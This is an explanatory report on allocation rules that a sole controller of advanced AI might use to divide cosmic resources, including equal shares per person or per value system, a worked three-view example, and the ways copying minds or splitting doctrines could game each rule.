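# How a sole controller of advanced AI could divide resources among people and value systems

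## What the controller divides and how a division is scored

A sole controller of advanced AI is a person, group or state that alone directs the most capable AI and so can decide what becomes of the world's resources. Such a controller could impose its own values on everything. If it chose to share instead, it would need an allocation rule, which is a procedure that turns facts about the claimants into a division of resources or of chances to control them. Candidates include equal shares for every person, equal shares for every value system (a set of views, held by one person or many, about which outcomes are better), a simulated bargain, an imagined parliament of moral views, and lotteries. How the controller came to power and whether it had any right to that power are separate questions that a good division does not settle.

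*The value of moral diversity* describes one way to reach such a position, a coup in which AI lets a small group inside a leading AI company, a government or both take power and entrench it permanently. The paper is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might shape the long-run future. What a controller willing to share should then do depends a good deal on what there is to divide.

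### The resources and the disagreement

Fin Moorhouse, a Forethought researcher, points out in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that most physical resources are in space. He adds that expansion into space could take decades rather than centuries or millennia once AI speeds up research and machines run the factories.

The stock of resources is vast but finite, because the universe is expanding. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives the distance a traveller can cover as the integral of v/a(t) over the journey time, where v is the traveller's speed and a(t) is the scale factor, a measure of how far space has stretched. For light that leaves today and travels forever, the integral is finite. The philosopher Toby Ord named the region within that distance the affectable universe, because nothing anyone does from now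 on can affect anything beyond it.

The same paper derives a limit on communication. Distant settlements eventually pass a point from which a signal can never reach home. If a civilisation spreads at about 26 per cent of the speed of light, half of the volume it finally occupies lies beyond that point. This share is 1 − 1/(1 + v)³, where v is the speed of travel as a fraction of light speed, so it approaches seven-eighths as v approaches 1. For much of what it divides, a controller therefore has to fix the division, and any enforcement it wants, before anyone leaves, because it cannot make changes later.

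Few people will ever visit distant galaxies. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* observes that most of the benefit a decision-maker can get from one is moral or ideological rather than personal. A dispute over distant galaxies is therefore mainly about what is worth having in the universe, and present-day moral agreement is a poor guide to how deep that dispute goes. Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), note that people now agree on health, wealth and autonomy partly because these serve almost any purpose. With enough power to optimise for what each person values, that agreement would break down. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure, might end up favouring a state of undifferentiated bliss. Someone who counts only the satisfaction of preferences would see little value in that state, because hardly any preferences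 would remain to satisfy.

### Why a controller might share

A controller could ask its AI systems which future is best and build that one. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would give a global dictatorship a good chance of turning out well, though a surprising number of their early readers expected it would. If there are moral facts, they argue, the correct view would probably strike most people as alien, and a ruler who learned it might not care to act on it. If there are none, ethics leaves too much open for different people to reach the same view through reflection. Even two convinced utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

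The argument gives only some controllers a reason to share. A controller that believes there is something to get right has reason to doubt that its present values deserve the whole affectable universe. But one that cares only about its own values, and thinks that nobody else's will ever converge on them, has if anything a reason to share less. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that they would see an argument for seeking personal power if they were sure that no convergence would occur. Some methods of handling uncertainty also don't lead to a division. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay on how the cosmos might be divided between ordinary and exotic values, mentions one called "My Favorite Theory", in which a person acts on whichever moral theory seems most likely. A controller with 51 per cent confidence in one theory and 49 per cent in another would then give everything to the first.

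Fairness is a different kind of reason to divide resources, and it applies even to a controller who has no doubts. Forethought's piece on moral diversity leaves fairness out of its models but lists the unfairness of extreme concentration as a further reason to spread power. Material abundance does not answer this objection. The LessWrong post *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a scenario in which people's wealth before advanced AI determines their permanent property rights over the cosmos, even though the underclass in that scenario is rich by 2026 standards. It is less clear what fairness requires. *Stratified Utopia* defends giving one set of values 99 per cent of the cosmos and another 1 per cent, because each then gets about 99 per cent of what it wants, but admits that there is something troubling about calling this fair. People who judge fairness by shares of the cosmos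 will object to the split, though they may well accept it if they judge by satisfaction instead.

A controller may also share because pursuing one set of values alone wastes a great deal by the standards of others. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society in which most people have ordinary hopes for the future and a smaller group holds total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The majority turns the Milky Way into a paradise, the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies, and both groups get nearly the best future they could want. A sole controller from the majority would have left the other galaxies unused, while one from the minority would have taken the Milky Way as well and gained almost nothing from it.

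Value can also be lost on moral public goods, which many people want to exist for moral reasons but would not each pay for alone. Forethought works through a model with $100 trillion of wealth and three things to buy: basic goods, simulated copies of oneself, and a shared good that each person values only slightly. A dictator who owns everything spends $400 on basic goods and the rest on copies of himself. Ten billion people who each own $10,000 and coordinate perfectly spend $100 each on basic goods and the rest on the shared good, because everyone matches each dollar a person commits, for a total of ten billion dollars. Without coordination they behave as the dictator does, so in this model spreading the wealth achieves nothing by itself. The result also depends on the shape of people's preferences, and for some shapes a dictator would fund more of the shared good than the coordinated crowd.

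### Linear, satiable and resource-compatible value systems

How much a division can achieve depends mostly on how much each value system gains from additional resources. Under a linear value system, twice the resources are twice as good, without limit. Total utilitarianism is the usual example, since a second galaxy full of happy lives adds as much value as the first. Linear wants can also be selfish. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want galaxies as collector's items, or more and more shrines to their own image.

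A satiable value system gets nearly all it wants from a small amount of resources. *Stratified Utopia* gives the example of the part of the mind that enjoys weekend parties, which would not be happier to learn that the universe was ten times larger, or sadder to learn that it was a tenth of the size. Such introspection is weak evidence, as the essay acknowledges. Some everyday wants are also comparative, and a person who wants to outrank a neighbour can keep wanting more for as long as the neighbour does.

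One reason to expect linear wants to matter more as wealth grows is that a very rich person soon satisfies the wants that level off and can spend the rest on those that don't. Forethought adds two theoretical arguments. First, given some standard technical axioms, only theories that are linear in population size make the value of doing good here independent of how much good exists in remote galaxies. Second, even a theory that says value levels off will look roughly linear to people whose own contribution is a tiny part of the universe's total, because a short stretch of a gentle curve is nearly straight.

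Two value systems are resource-compatible when the same resources can largely satisfy both at once. Sometimes this is because they care about different resources, for example if one cares about the Milky Way and the other about everything beyond it. In other cases, both can be satisfied by a hybrid good, which is a use of resources that scores well on both systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who value only bliss and people who chiefly value wisdom could build one society of beings who are very blissful and very wise. Similar value systems are not always compatible. Two believers who both prize worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

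Hybrid goods are less promising for linear value systems, because the best use of a galaxy on one view is likely to be very specific and to lack what the other view values. Forethought points out that even a perfect hybrid good only doubles what two equal linear parties get, since each then gets full value from two galaxies instead of one. A hundredfold gain would require a single good that was nearly ideal for a hundred different value systems.

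People with different values can also improve on a division afterwards through moral trade, which Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering, while her friend Paul cares about global poverty and thinks that animals have no moral standing. Victoria starts to give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty, Paul stops eating meat, and each thinks the world is better for it. Both must prefer the result to what would have happened with no deal, and how they divide the gain depends on how they negotiate. The main practical obstacle is trust, because Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to the diet and that he would not have given up meat anyway, and no contract can establish the second.

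### Attainable value

Divisions can be compared on a scale where 1 is attainable value, the value of the best feasible future according to a given value system. Any other future is scored as a fraction of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this scale in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) and its sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*, where they consider how likely the future is to be "mostly great", meaning that it captures most of the value it could have had. They define the fractions using gambles. One future is twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction within a few hundred years otherwise, is exactly as good as the second for certain. A future worth 0.1 is therefore as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise.

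On this scale, a delightful future can score close to 0. One example is a society of a hundred billion free and very happy people who have restored the Earth to health but never use the rest of the cosmos. A satiable value system centred on human life might score that society near 1, but a total utilitarian would score it near 0, because billions of galaxies that could have held equally good lives stay empty. A society that used those galaxies could still score low, because value may depend on several things at once. If value is the product of five factors and a society gets each of them half right, it scores about 3 per cent. MacAskill estimates that, given survival, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of what it might be.

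In the discussion thread, Moorhouse warns against picturing a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. The joy and freedom in it would be real, and it could still be vastly better than the present. A low score measures how much value people passed up, and everyone alive could still be content.

Dividing resources makes scores in the middle of this scale possible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against treating the future's value as all or nothing, since different groups may each control part of the future's resources. If a group with a linear value system controls a third of the resources, it can achieve a third of the value it could get from all of them, whatever the other groups do with their shares.

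### The three-view case

A small example lets us compare allocation rules numerically. It has 100 units of resources and 100 people, who hold three views among them.

- The Home view has 90 adherents. They want a good life on and around Earth, and 1 unit is enough to give them everything they want.
- The Growth view has 6. They want as many flourishing lives as possible, and their view is linear.
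- The Shrine view has 4. They want resources turned into monuments to their faith, and their view is linear too.

Each view scores 1 if it gets all it could want. Home's score equals the number of units it holds, up to a maximum of 1. Growth and Shrine each score 0.01 for every unit they hold. Home is resource-compatible with either of the others because it needs only 1 unit. Growth and Shrine are not resource-compatible with each other, because a unit that becomes a monument supports no lives. No group regards another's use of resources as worse than leaving them unused, so no score falls below 0 and the case does not involve threats.

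Two harsher assumptions are that no trade takes place after the division and that any resources a satisfied view holds beyond its needs lie idle. Without them, Home's adherents could sell or give away what they didn't need, and the outcome would depend on the traders' skill as much as on the merits of the rule. The first assumption is also somewhat realistic over cosmic distances. In Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some resources to pure bliss if Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, will run copies of Earl. Earl has no easy way to check that Andy is doing so, because from so far away a computer running copies of Earl may look much like one running something else.

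The groups in the three-view case resemble those in Forethought's piece on moral diversity: easygoers, whose wants level off; "bodhisattvas", who want to fill the universe with flourishing beings; and rivals, whose linear wants conflict with those of the bodhisattvas. In Forethought's model, the groups divide resources by auction, and the easygoers bid for nearby space and leave the remote galaxies to the other two groups. The three-view case has no auction, so the allocation rule has to determine which group gets which resources. The figures of 90, 6 and 4 make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of how common such people are.

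The baseline is a ruler who imposes a single view.

| View imposed | Units idle | Home | Growth | Shrine | Average over views | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Growth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Shrine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The average over views is one third whichever view the ruler picks. Averaging over people gives a Home ruler a very high score even with 99 units idle, because 90 of the 100 people have all they want. Neither average is neutral. The first gives four believers in monuments as much weight as ninety people who want a decent life. The second barely changes when almost everything that six people think matters is lost. The main figure below is the average over views, but the separate scores give more information.

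The highest average over views that any division can reach is 0.663. This happens when Home receives 1 unit and scores 1, and Growth and Shrine use the other 99 units and score a combined 0.99, however those units are split between them. A ruler who cared about Home and Growth but not at all about Shrine would therefore reach the maximum while giving Shrine nothing, because the average falls when units are wasted but not necessarily when a view is excluded. *Stratified Utopia* refers to roughly this kind of autocrat when it lists autocracy among the ways that ordinary and exotic values might both be satisfied.

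The case also shows how far uncertainty can lead a controller to share. Suppose it gives 90 per cent credence to Growth and 5 per cent each to Home and Shrine, and wants to maximise expected score. Moving 1 unit from Growth to Home lowers the expected score by 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and raises it by 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the controller gives Home the unit. It would do so at any credence in Home above 0.9 per cent. This is the reasoning behind Moorhouse and MacAskill's advice to give easily satisfied views a small fraction of all resources. The other 99 units all go to Growth, because each adds eighteen times as much expected score there as it would with Shrine. Maximising expected score therefore protects satiable views with few resources, but gives nothing to a linear view that the controller thinks unlikely. A linear minority has to rely on fairness, bargaining, or a controller that handles uncertainty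 differently.

By convention, the calculation gives the best future on each view the same value, 1. Growth's adherents might reply that far more is at stake on their view than on Home's, and that using the same value for both hides this. Ord meets this difficulty when measuring the gains from moral trade. If moral theories differ on how much better an outcome is in percentage terms, he sees no clear way to weight the percentages into an average, and many theories would not allow such measurement at all. It is therefore safest to read the scores in the three-view case one view at a time.

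This report asks three questions about every rule: what it rewards, meaning which facts about a claimant bring a larger share; how claimants can game it, either by splitting (presenting one value system as several) or by misreporting (stating false preferences); and what share of attainable value it captures. Imposition rewards only agreement with the ruler, so 4 people can take everything from 96. Claimants gain nothing by splitting, but they can gain by influencing the ruler. Forethought expects a lone dictator to attract yes-men who depend on him entirely and will not argue for values he does not already hold, which also makes his view of what other people want unreliable. Imposition's average score of one third is about half of what the same 100 units could yield.

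## Equal shares per person

Under this rule, the controller draws up a list of people, gives everyone on it an equal share of resources and lets each person decide how to use their share. If there are R units to divide and N people on the list, the n adherents of a value system together control R × n/N units. The controller has to decide who goes on the list, when the list closes and what counts as a unit, but does not have to find out what anyone believes or wants.

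### The list and the cut-off date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defended one such list while working on a related problem. He proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an extremely advanced AI would do what people would broadly agree on if they knew more, could consider more arguments and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains why he would consult every human now alive and nobody else. He leaves out animals partly because people who care about them can use their own influence to protect them. He leaves out the dead because they play no part in current politics and cannot object. He includes small children and uncontacted tribes, who also have no power, because they will live in the future that results and ignoring them would be callous.

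Some of these reasons concern who could make trouble rather than who deserves a share, so they carry less weight for a sole controller, which can ignore protests. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's power. Everyone alive during a dangerous transition to superintelligent AI bears its risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she also receive some of the benefits if things go well. This would put the cut-off date at the transition itself. The argument supports a share for everyone alive then, but it doesn't show that the shares should be equal or that a child born a year later should get one.

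### What a share consists of

The controller could measure equal shares in energy, matter or whole galaxies. Energy is easy to meter, and almost every project needs it. Matter may be fairer to people who want to build things, such as monuments. Neither measure accounts for location. By the time a ship reaches a remote galaxy, the stars there will have burned some of their fuel, and the owner on Earth may never learn what happened to the galaxy. A controller that counts galaxies would therefore have to weight them by distance, and the choice of weights would favor some people over others. People who want to use their share soon would want distant galaxies to count for much less than near ones, while a patient total utilitarian would accept a smaller difference.

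A 2026 proposal to divide the Sun's output illustrates how equal shares might work in practice. Each person would own one nine-billionth of the Sun's roughly 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. That share is about 4 × 10¹⁶ watts, roughly two thousand times what all of humanity uses today. Few owners could use that much power themselves, so most would rent it out. Anyone could run solar panels up to their own share for free, but a company that collected more would have to rent the difference. Owners would post their prices in a register, and the state would match the company with the cheapest unclaimed power and bill the company for it. The scheme resembles Alaska's payments to its residents from oil revenue, and it would be fairly easy to enforce because large solar arrays are hard to hide.

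Giving each person an equal share of sunlight also has practical problems. A charge on sunlight would discourage the first companies to build collectors, when almost all of the Sun's light still goes to waste. If owners could choose their tenants, energy companies might hire only people who agreed to rent them their light cheaply. Someone would have to protect the light that falls on Earth and stop collectors in close orbits from shading those further out. Land on Mars would be harder to divide than sunlight because plots vary in quality.

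The scheme does not cover other stars. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars are within reach, which is about 100 million to 10 billion for each person now alive.

### The rule in the three-view case

With 100 units and 100 people, everyone gets one unit.

| View | People | Units received | Units used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 90 | 90 | 1 | 1 |
| Growth | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.06 |
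| Shrine | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.04 |

The average over views is 0.367, barely above the 0.333 that a ruler achieves by imposing a single view and far below the maximum of 0.663. Home's adherents receive ninety times what they need, so 89 units go unused. A linear value system achieves the same fraction of its attainable value as its adherents make up of the population, so a linear view with one adherent in a city of a million would get a millionth. The average over people is 0.905, about the same as under a Home ruler.

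The low average over views depends heavily on the assumption that Home's adherents can't pass on what they don't need. If they gave all 89 spare units to the other two views, the average would reach the maximum. Real owners would probably sell or give away a lot of their surplus, though without coordination they would still spend too little on moral public goods.

### The case for equal shares

The rule is easy to state and check. If a controller publishes the list of people and the size of the unit, anyone can work out what each person should have received. Nobody gains by lying about their preferences, because a Shrine believer who claims to hold the Home view still gets one unit. Splitting a doctrine into sects doesn't help either, because the number of believers stays the same. People could gain only by faking the number of people.

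Bostrom and colleagues also argue for sharing widely as a form of insurance. Nobody yet knows who will control superintelligent AI, and most people gain less from each further increase in wealth or power. They would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a one-in-ten chance of power over ten lives, so they have reason to agree in advance to spread the gains widely. Growth's adherents don't have this reason, because they value resources linearly and so value one unit for certain as much as a 1 per cent chance of all 100 units.

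Supporters also argue that equal shares are a focal point (or Schelling point), an option people can settle on without negotiating because each expects the others to choose it. Each exception to "one person, one share" would, in their view, invite another. Some supporters think any reasonable division is so much better than a fight for control of the most capable AI that haggling over details makes no sense.

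Equal shares are probably not as strong a focal point as this. A commenter on the Arbital page lists several rivals: weighting people by their present influence, giving equal weight to every human who has ever lived, and giving weight to the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter then imagines becoming a well-meaning dictator of the world tomorrow, and says people would justifiably object both to redistributing everything equally among the living and to leaving holdings as they are. Equal shares would also reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator, whose cooperation might be needed beforehand. Other sceptics expect a few powerful people to strike an ad hoc deal among themselves and think equal weights have almost no chance.

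Because a sole controller can impose the rule, this last objection loses its force, but so does much of the argument from agreement. Simplicity matters most if the controller is a group whose members must agree, or if it promised to share before it took power and outsiders want to check whether it has kept that promise.

### The living and the unborn

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, compares four rules and asks what each would encourage people to do now if they expected it to apply later.

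- **By current control.** Resources go to people in proportion to what they already own or could seize, including AI systems. Hubinger thinks this would be a moral catastrophe if the owners did nothing good with their wealth. It would also encourage people to grab control of AI systems when they could be working to make them safe.
- **Equally per person.** Everyone alive gets the same. Hubinger's objection is that this turns the living into oligarchs over everyone who comes later and may lock in their values.
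- **By value produced.** An AI sends resources wherever they do the most good, with no special treatment for existing people. He finds this closest to the ideal but notes that it gives nobody a reason to behave well now, and that living people may refuse it.
- **By past contribution.** Resources go to those who did the most good beforehand. He thinks this creates the best incentives, although past benefactors may not go on to use their wealth well.

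He favours some mixture of value produced and past contribution, and expects that a well-aligned superintelligence would find something better than all four. Participants in the same discussion questioned both criteria. Selfish people would have a strong reason to prevent a division by value produced, since the best use of the matter in their bodies might not involve keeping them alive. Rewards for past contribution could encourage recklessness. A selfish person with a 10 per cent chance of saving the world may prefer to try rather than leave it to someone with a 15 per cent chance, because nobody will be around to penalise a failure. One suggested remedy was to cap the reward at a fairly low level.

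One participant answered the charge of oligarchy by saying there was nothing wrong with living people pursuing their own aims. The participant argued that utilitarians who want more for future generations should provide it from their own shares, and that if they demand that others contribute, they invite others to treat them the same way. A critic replied that people who didn't know whether they would live early or late would not give everything to the early ones. The defender refused to reason from that position because early and late people may differ systematically. The defender added that if there were a sound argument for helping later people, a superintelligence acting for the living would find it and act on it.

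The defence is persuasive about property that people already hold. But no living person made the distant galaxies, and the rule has to settle who should own them. Barrett and Schmidt observe in *Longtermist political philosophy* that one person's welfare arguably matters as much as anyone else's, no matter when they live. If so, a person's birth date is a weak reason to leave them with nothing. In the three-view case, only the Growth view would use its resources to create new lives. Future people would then depend on the 6 units that its six adherents happen to hold, while 89 other units go unused.

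A controller can't calculate equal shares for future people until it has decided how many there will be, and that number depends on how it divides the resources. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable stars could support something like 10³⁵ biological human lives, or perhaps 10⁵⁸ digital ones. Heikkinen (2026) also points out, in *Equality and the Future*, that if equality across generations is good in itself, we seem to have a reason not to create people who would be better off than us, since their existence would make human history as a whole more unequal.

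Paying everyone the same regular income might still leave earlier generations far richer than later ones. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a population a thousand years after superintelligence arrives, with 8 billion people from before it, now immortal, and 92 billion born since. Everyone receives the same basic income, but the older group has had a thousand years to invest it, so its members are "as gods" compared with the newcomers.

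### Copies, children and converts

Because the division depends only on numbers, a group gains by having more people on the list before it closes. Hubinger lists this among the rule's faults, since it encourages people to spread their ideals and to create others who share them. The defender of equal shares replied that advanced AI will arrive too soon for this to matter much, and that people could agree not to race to increase their numbers. This reply is fairly convincing for ordinary births, but less so if the list closes after AI has changed how quickly new people can appear. Alexander expects artificial wombs and robot nannies to let one person have thousands or millions of children, so any payment per head would need a limit on the number of children.

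Digital minds can multiply faster still. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software is quick and cheap to copy if there is hardware to run it, so population growth that would take humans centuries could happen in a fraction of a lifetime.

Suppose the four Shrine adherents together make 96 copies of themselves before the cut-off, and the controller counts each copy as a person. The list then has 196 people, 100 of whom are Shrine adherents.

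| | Home units | Growth units | Shrine units | Units idle | Average over views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | 90 | 6 | 4 | 89 | 0.367 |
| After copying | 45.9 | 3.1 | 51.0 | 44.9 | 0.514 |

Shrine's score rises from 0.04 to 0.51, and Growth's falls by almost half. Home loses 44 units, but its adherents still have everything they want. The average score across views rises because most of what the copies take would have gone unused. A controller that looked only at the average would welcome the copying, even though this trick took half of the resources held by Growth's adherents.

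They would have every reason to do the same. If copying used no resources, a race between the two linear views would keep raising the average until there were 9,000 people on the list. At that point Home's 90 adherents would hold exactly the 1 unit they need for a good life, and each additional copy would push them further below that amount. In practice copying uses resources, so the race would also consume part of what the two views were competing for.

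Conversion is slower but has a similar effect. Shrine gains one unit for each new believer, so it would need 47 converts to hold 51 units. If they all came from Home, the remaining 43 Home adherents would still have far more than enough. A missionary movement could therefore gain much of the resources without lowering anyone else's score.

**Counting copies as one claimant.** The controller could treat an original and all its copies as a single person. Each Shrine adherent would then share one unit with their 24 copies, and Shrine would be back to 4 units. But it is hard to define a copy. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. If the controller merges only exact copies, the Shrine group can alter each one slightly so that it counts separately. If the controller also merges close copies, it needs a threshold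 of similarity, and copies who have lived apart for a century may have little in common.

**An early cut-off.** Closing the list of claimants before anyone can copy minds also limits Shrine to 4 units. The controller should choose a date that has already passed when it announces the rule, since a future date would prompt people to rush to create claimants. An early date leaves out more people, which makes the charge of oligarchy harder to answer. It also only partly protects against conversion, because people can still change their views after the list closes and take their shares with them.

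**Shares inherited from parents.** Under this fix, anyone who creates a new person must give up part of their own share to provide for that person. Someone who makes 24 copies of themselves divides one unit among 25 people, so each has 0.04. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar adjustment for elections, with people who duplicate themselves sharing their voting power with their copies.

Inheritance seems the best of the three because the controller needs no theory of what makes two minds the same person. A child, a near-copy and an exact copy all draw on their creator's share. Inheritance also limits the effect of the Growth view, whose adherents would create as many people as they could even if they had no wish to exploit the rule. If those people could claim shares of the common stock, Growth's adherents would take over the division by doing what they think is right. Under inheritance,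 the new people live on Growth's 6 units.

The harm falls on children who had no say in how many siblings they have or whether their parents gave everything away. Shulman and Bostrom mention two safeguards: a bond, large enough to meet the child's needs, that parents must post before creating someone, and a quota of permits to reproduce. If each person starts with 100 million stars, poverty through inheritance could take a long time to appear. Neither inheritance nor these safeguards address conversion.

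### Digital minds as claimants

Copies made to win a larger share are part of a wider problem, which is that some digital minds may have interests that matter in their own right. If they do, a controller would need a good reason to exclude them. Shulman and Bostrom endorse the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came into existence. Under this principle, a controller could not deny a human-like digital mind a share just because it was made by copying.

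But counting digital minds equally could impoverish humans. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid to everyone, human and digital. As the digital population grew, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive, towards the much lower cost of running a digital mind. If the state tried to equalise benefits instead of payments, humans would do even worse, because the money that buys a human one day of life might buy a digital mind a year.

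A cut-off date is also a problem because many digital minds may have short lives. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete older minds and replace them with newer ones on the same hardware. A list of everyone who exists on a particular day would include a mind started an hour earlier and miss one deleted the night before. Hardware owners would also have an incentive to run as many small minds as possible on that day.

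Digital minds might have strong claims for reasons other than their numbers. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, perhaps because it thinks faster or feels more intense pleasure. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticises their paper for conflating the claims of such individuals with the combined claims of a very large population. The distinction matters a great deal under equal shares, because a thousand minds of ordinary capacity would receive a thousand shares, while a single mind that gets a thousand times more wellbeing from each unit of resources than a human does would still receive one.

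Shulman and Bostrom test limits on copying by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. They argue that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would restrict reproduction, so comparable limits on digital minds may also be acceptable. Inherited shares pass this test as long as they apply to everyone. A rule that gave humans full shares and digital minds nothing would fail the test, at least for minds that closely resemble ours.

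They find a compromise attractive in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would think this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving everything to the super-beneficiaries. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because even 0.01 per cent would be an enormous fortune. Equal shares would produce the same split if there were 9,999 digital minds for each human, or about 80 trillion in all. If new digital minds kept receiving equal shares, the human share would keep shrinking. A controller who wanted to preserve the compromise would have to fix humanity's portion before the digital population grew, and then prevent a digital majority from voting it away.

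## Equal shares per value system

Equal shares per person give almost nothing to a linear view with few adherents. If the controller counts views instead of people, that view gets as much as any other. The controller lists the value systems and gives each of the M systems on the list R/M units. Each system's adherents, or an AI acting for them, could then use its share as the system directs.

The controller has to decide whether a value system needs living adherents to qualify, who speaks for a system when its adherents disagree, and whether every system gets the same weight. The hardest decision is how to separate one system from another, because this determines the number of systems, M, and therefore the size of every share.

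In the three-view case, each view receives 33.3 units.

| View | Units received | Units used | Score | Units per adherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 33.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Growth | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.33 | 5.6 |
| Shrine | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.33 | 8.3 |

The average over views is 0.556, compared with 0.367 under equal shares per person, and 32.3 units lie idle instead of 89. The improvement comes entirely from giving Home less. Under any weighting of the three views that gives Home at least the 1 unit it needs, the average is (2 − h)/3, where h is the fraction of the resources that Home receives. Equal shares could do much worse with a different list of views. With nine satiable views that each need 1 unit and one linear view, they would leave 81 of the 100 units idle.

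The rule gives more to each person whose value system is rare, so each Shrine adherent controls more than twenty times as much as each Home adherent. This could be a benefit. Forethought suggests that a powerful person with an unusual value system might develop the best version of it and alert others to a kind of good they had missed. But bad views can be rare too. Forethought guesses that people who would compete with the bodhisattvas for distant galaxies may be about as rare as the bodhisattvas, so the rule would probably help both.

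A system's share under this rule does not depend on how many people hold it, so there is no gain from winning converts but a large gain from founding a new system. A Home adherent who comes to want galaxies does better to start a fourth system, which would get 25 units of its own, than to join Growth or Shrine. Two churches that resolve their differences and merge lose half of their combined share.

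### Splitting a doctrine

Suppose Growth's six adherents announce that they hold two doctrines, one about flourishing humans and one about flourishing digital minds. The list now has four entries, each of which receives 25 units. Growth's total rises from 33.3 to 50 units, and Shrine's falls to 25. Home's also falls to 25, which is still enough to satisfy it fully. The average over views rises to 0.583 because some units that would have gone unused under Home now go to Growth. As with the copying of persons, a controller that tracked only the average would not detect the problem.

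If Growth's adherents present it as k doctrines and the other two value systems stay whole, Growth receives k/(k + 2) of the resources. With one doctrine per adherent, it would receive 75 units. Shrine's adherents would also have to split their value system to protect their share. Once the list had more than 100 entries, Home's single share would fall below the 1 unit it needs.

A value system is easier to create than a person or a digital copy, since it takes only a text. Forethought describes a scenario in which people tell superintelligent AI systems to invent millions of new value systems in a sincere search for moral insights. If a million of these were added to the list, Home would receive about a ten-thousandth of a unit. The controller could require every system to have at least one living adherent of its own. This would cap the list at the number of people, and if everyone then founded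 their own system, the result would be equal shares per person.

The controller can't assume that every split is a trick. Growth's adherents may really disagree about which lives are worth creating, and they may have had no reason to discover this until they had to decide how to use the galaxies they were offered.

### Telling value systems apart

The simplest method is self-description, in which groups register under names they choose. The controller needs no theory of what makes two views the same, and nobody can complain that an official has misunderstood their faith. But registration doesn't prevent a group from splitting to claim more shares, and it groups together people who share a name but want different things.

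The controller could instead count views as the same if their followers would use resources in the same way. Two creeds with different scriptures would then count as one if their followers would build identical monuments. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) discusses a strict test of this kind for people who want to follow whichever moral theory they find most credible. The test treats two theories as the same only if the person is certain of never facing a situation in which the theories prescribe different actions.

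This test catches splits that exist in name only, but a group can pass it with a trivial difference, such as a preference for slightly longer lives. It also breaks up views that seem to belong together. Home's 90 adherents probably have 90 different ideas of a good life on Earth. If each idea counted separately, there would be 92 systems, and Growth and Shrine would get 1.1 units each, less than they get under equal shares per person.

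Gustafsson reports a similar objection from MacAskill. Suppose someone is nearly certain of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, but is unsure how much more. The strict test treats each version of prioritarianism as a separate theory. The person finds each version less credible than utilitarianism, and so ends up following utilitarianism. Equal shares would have the opposite effect, because each version of prioritarianism would get its own share while utilitarianism would get only one. Gustafsson replies that if the versions clearly form a unit, there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, which people can use instead of the strict test. This is a fair defence of his approach, but a controller would still have to find that way of grouping theories.

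A looser test would merge two views if the best use of resources under each scored, say, 90 per cent or more under the other. But view A may be close to B, and B to C, while A and C are far apart. Any threshold also gives groups a reason to design variants that fall just short of it, since a variant that scored 89 per cent would earn a full extra share.

Voting theorists have studied the same problem in elections. In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, Tideman (1987) recalls being elected class treasurer at age 12 after nominating his opponent's best friend. He received 13 votes, his opponent 12 and her friend 11. He calls two or more candidates clones if no voter ranks any other candidate between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone does not change whether some member of the set wins or whether any particular candidate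 outside it wins.

Clones can hurt or help each other, depending on the voting rule. Charlotte took votes from Michelle because each voter had only one vote. Under the Borda rule, which gives a candidate a point for every rival ranked below them, a candidate gains from having a near-twin whom everyone ranks just below them. The natural counterpart of Tideman's condition for dividing resources is that adding a clone should not change any outsider's share. Equal shares per value system fail this condition, because Shrine loses 8.3 units when Growth splits.

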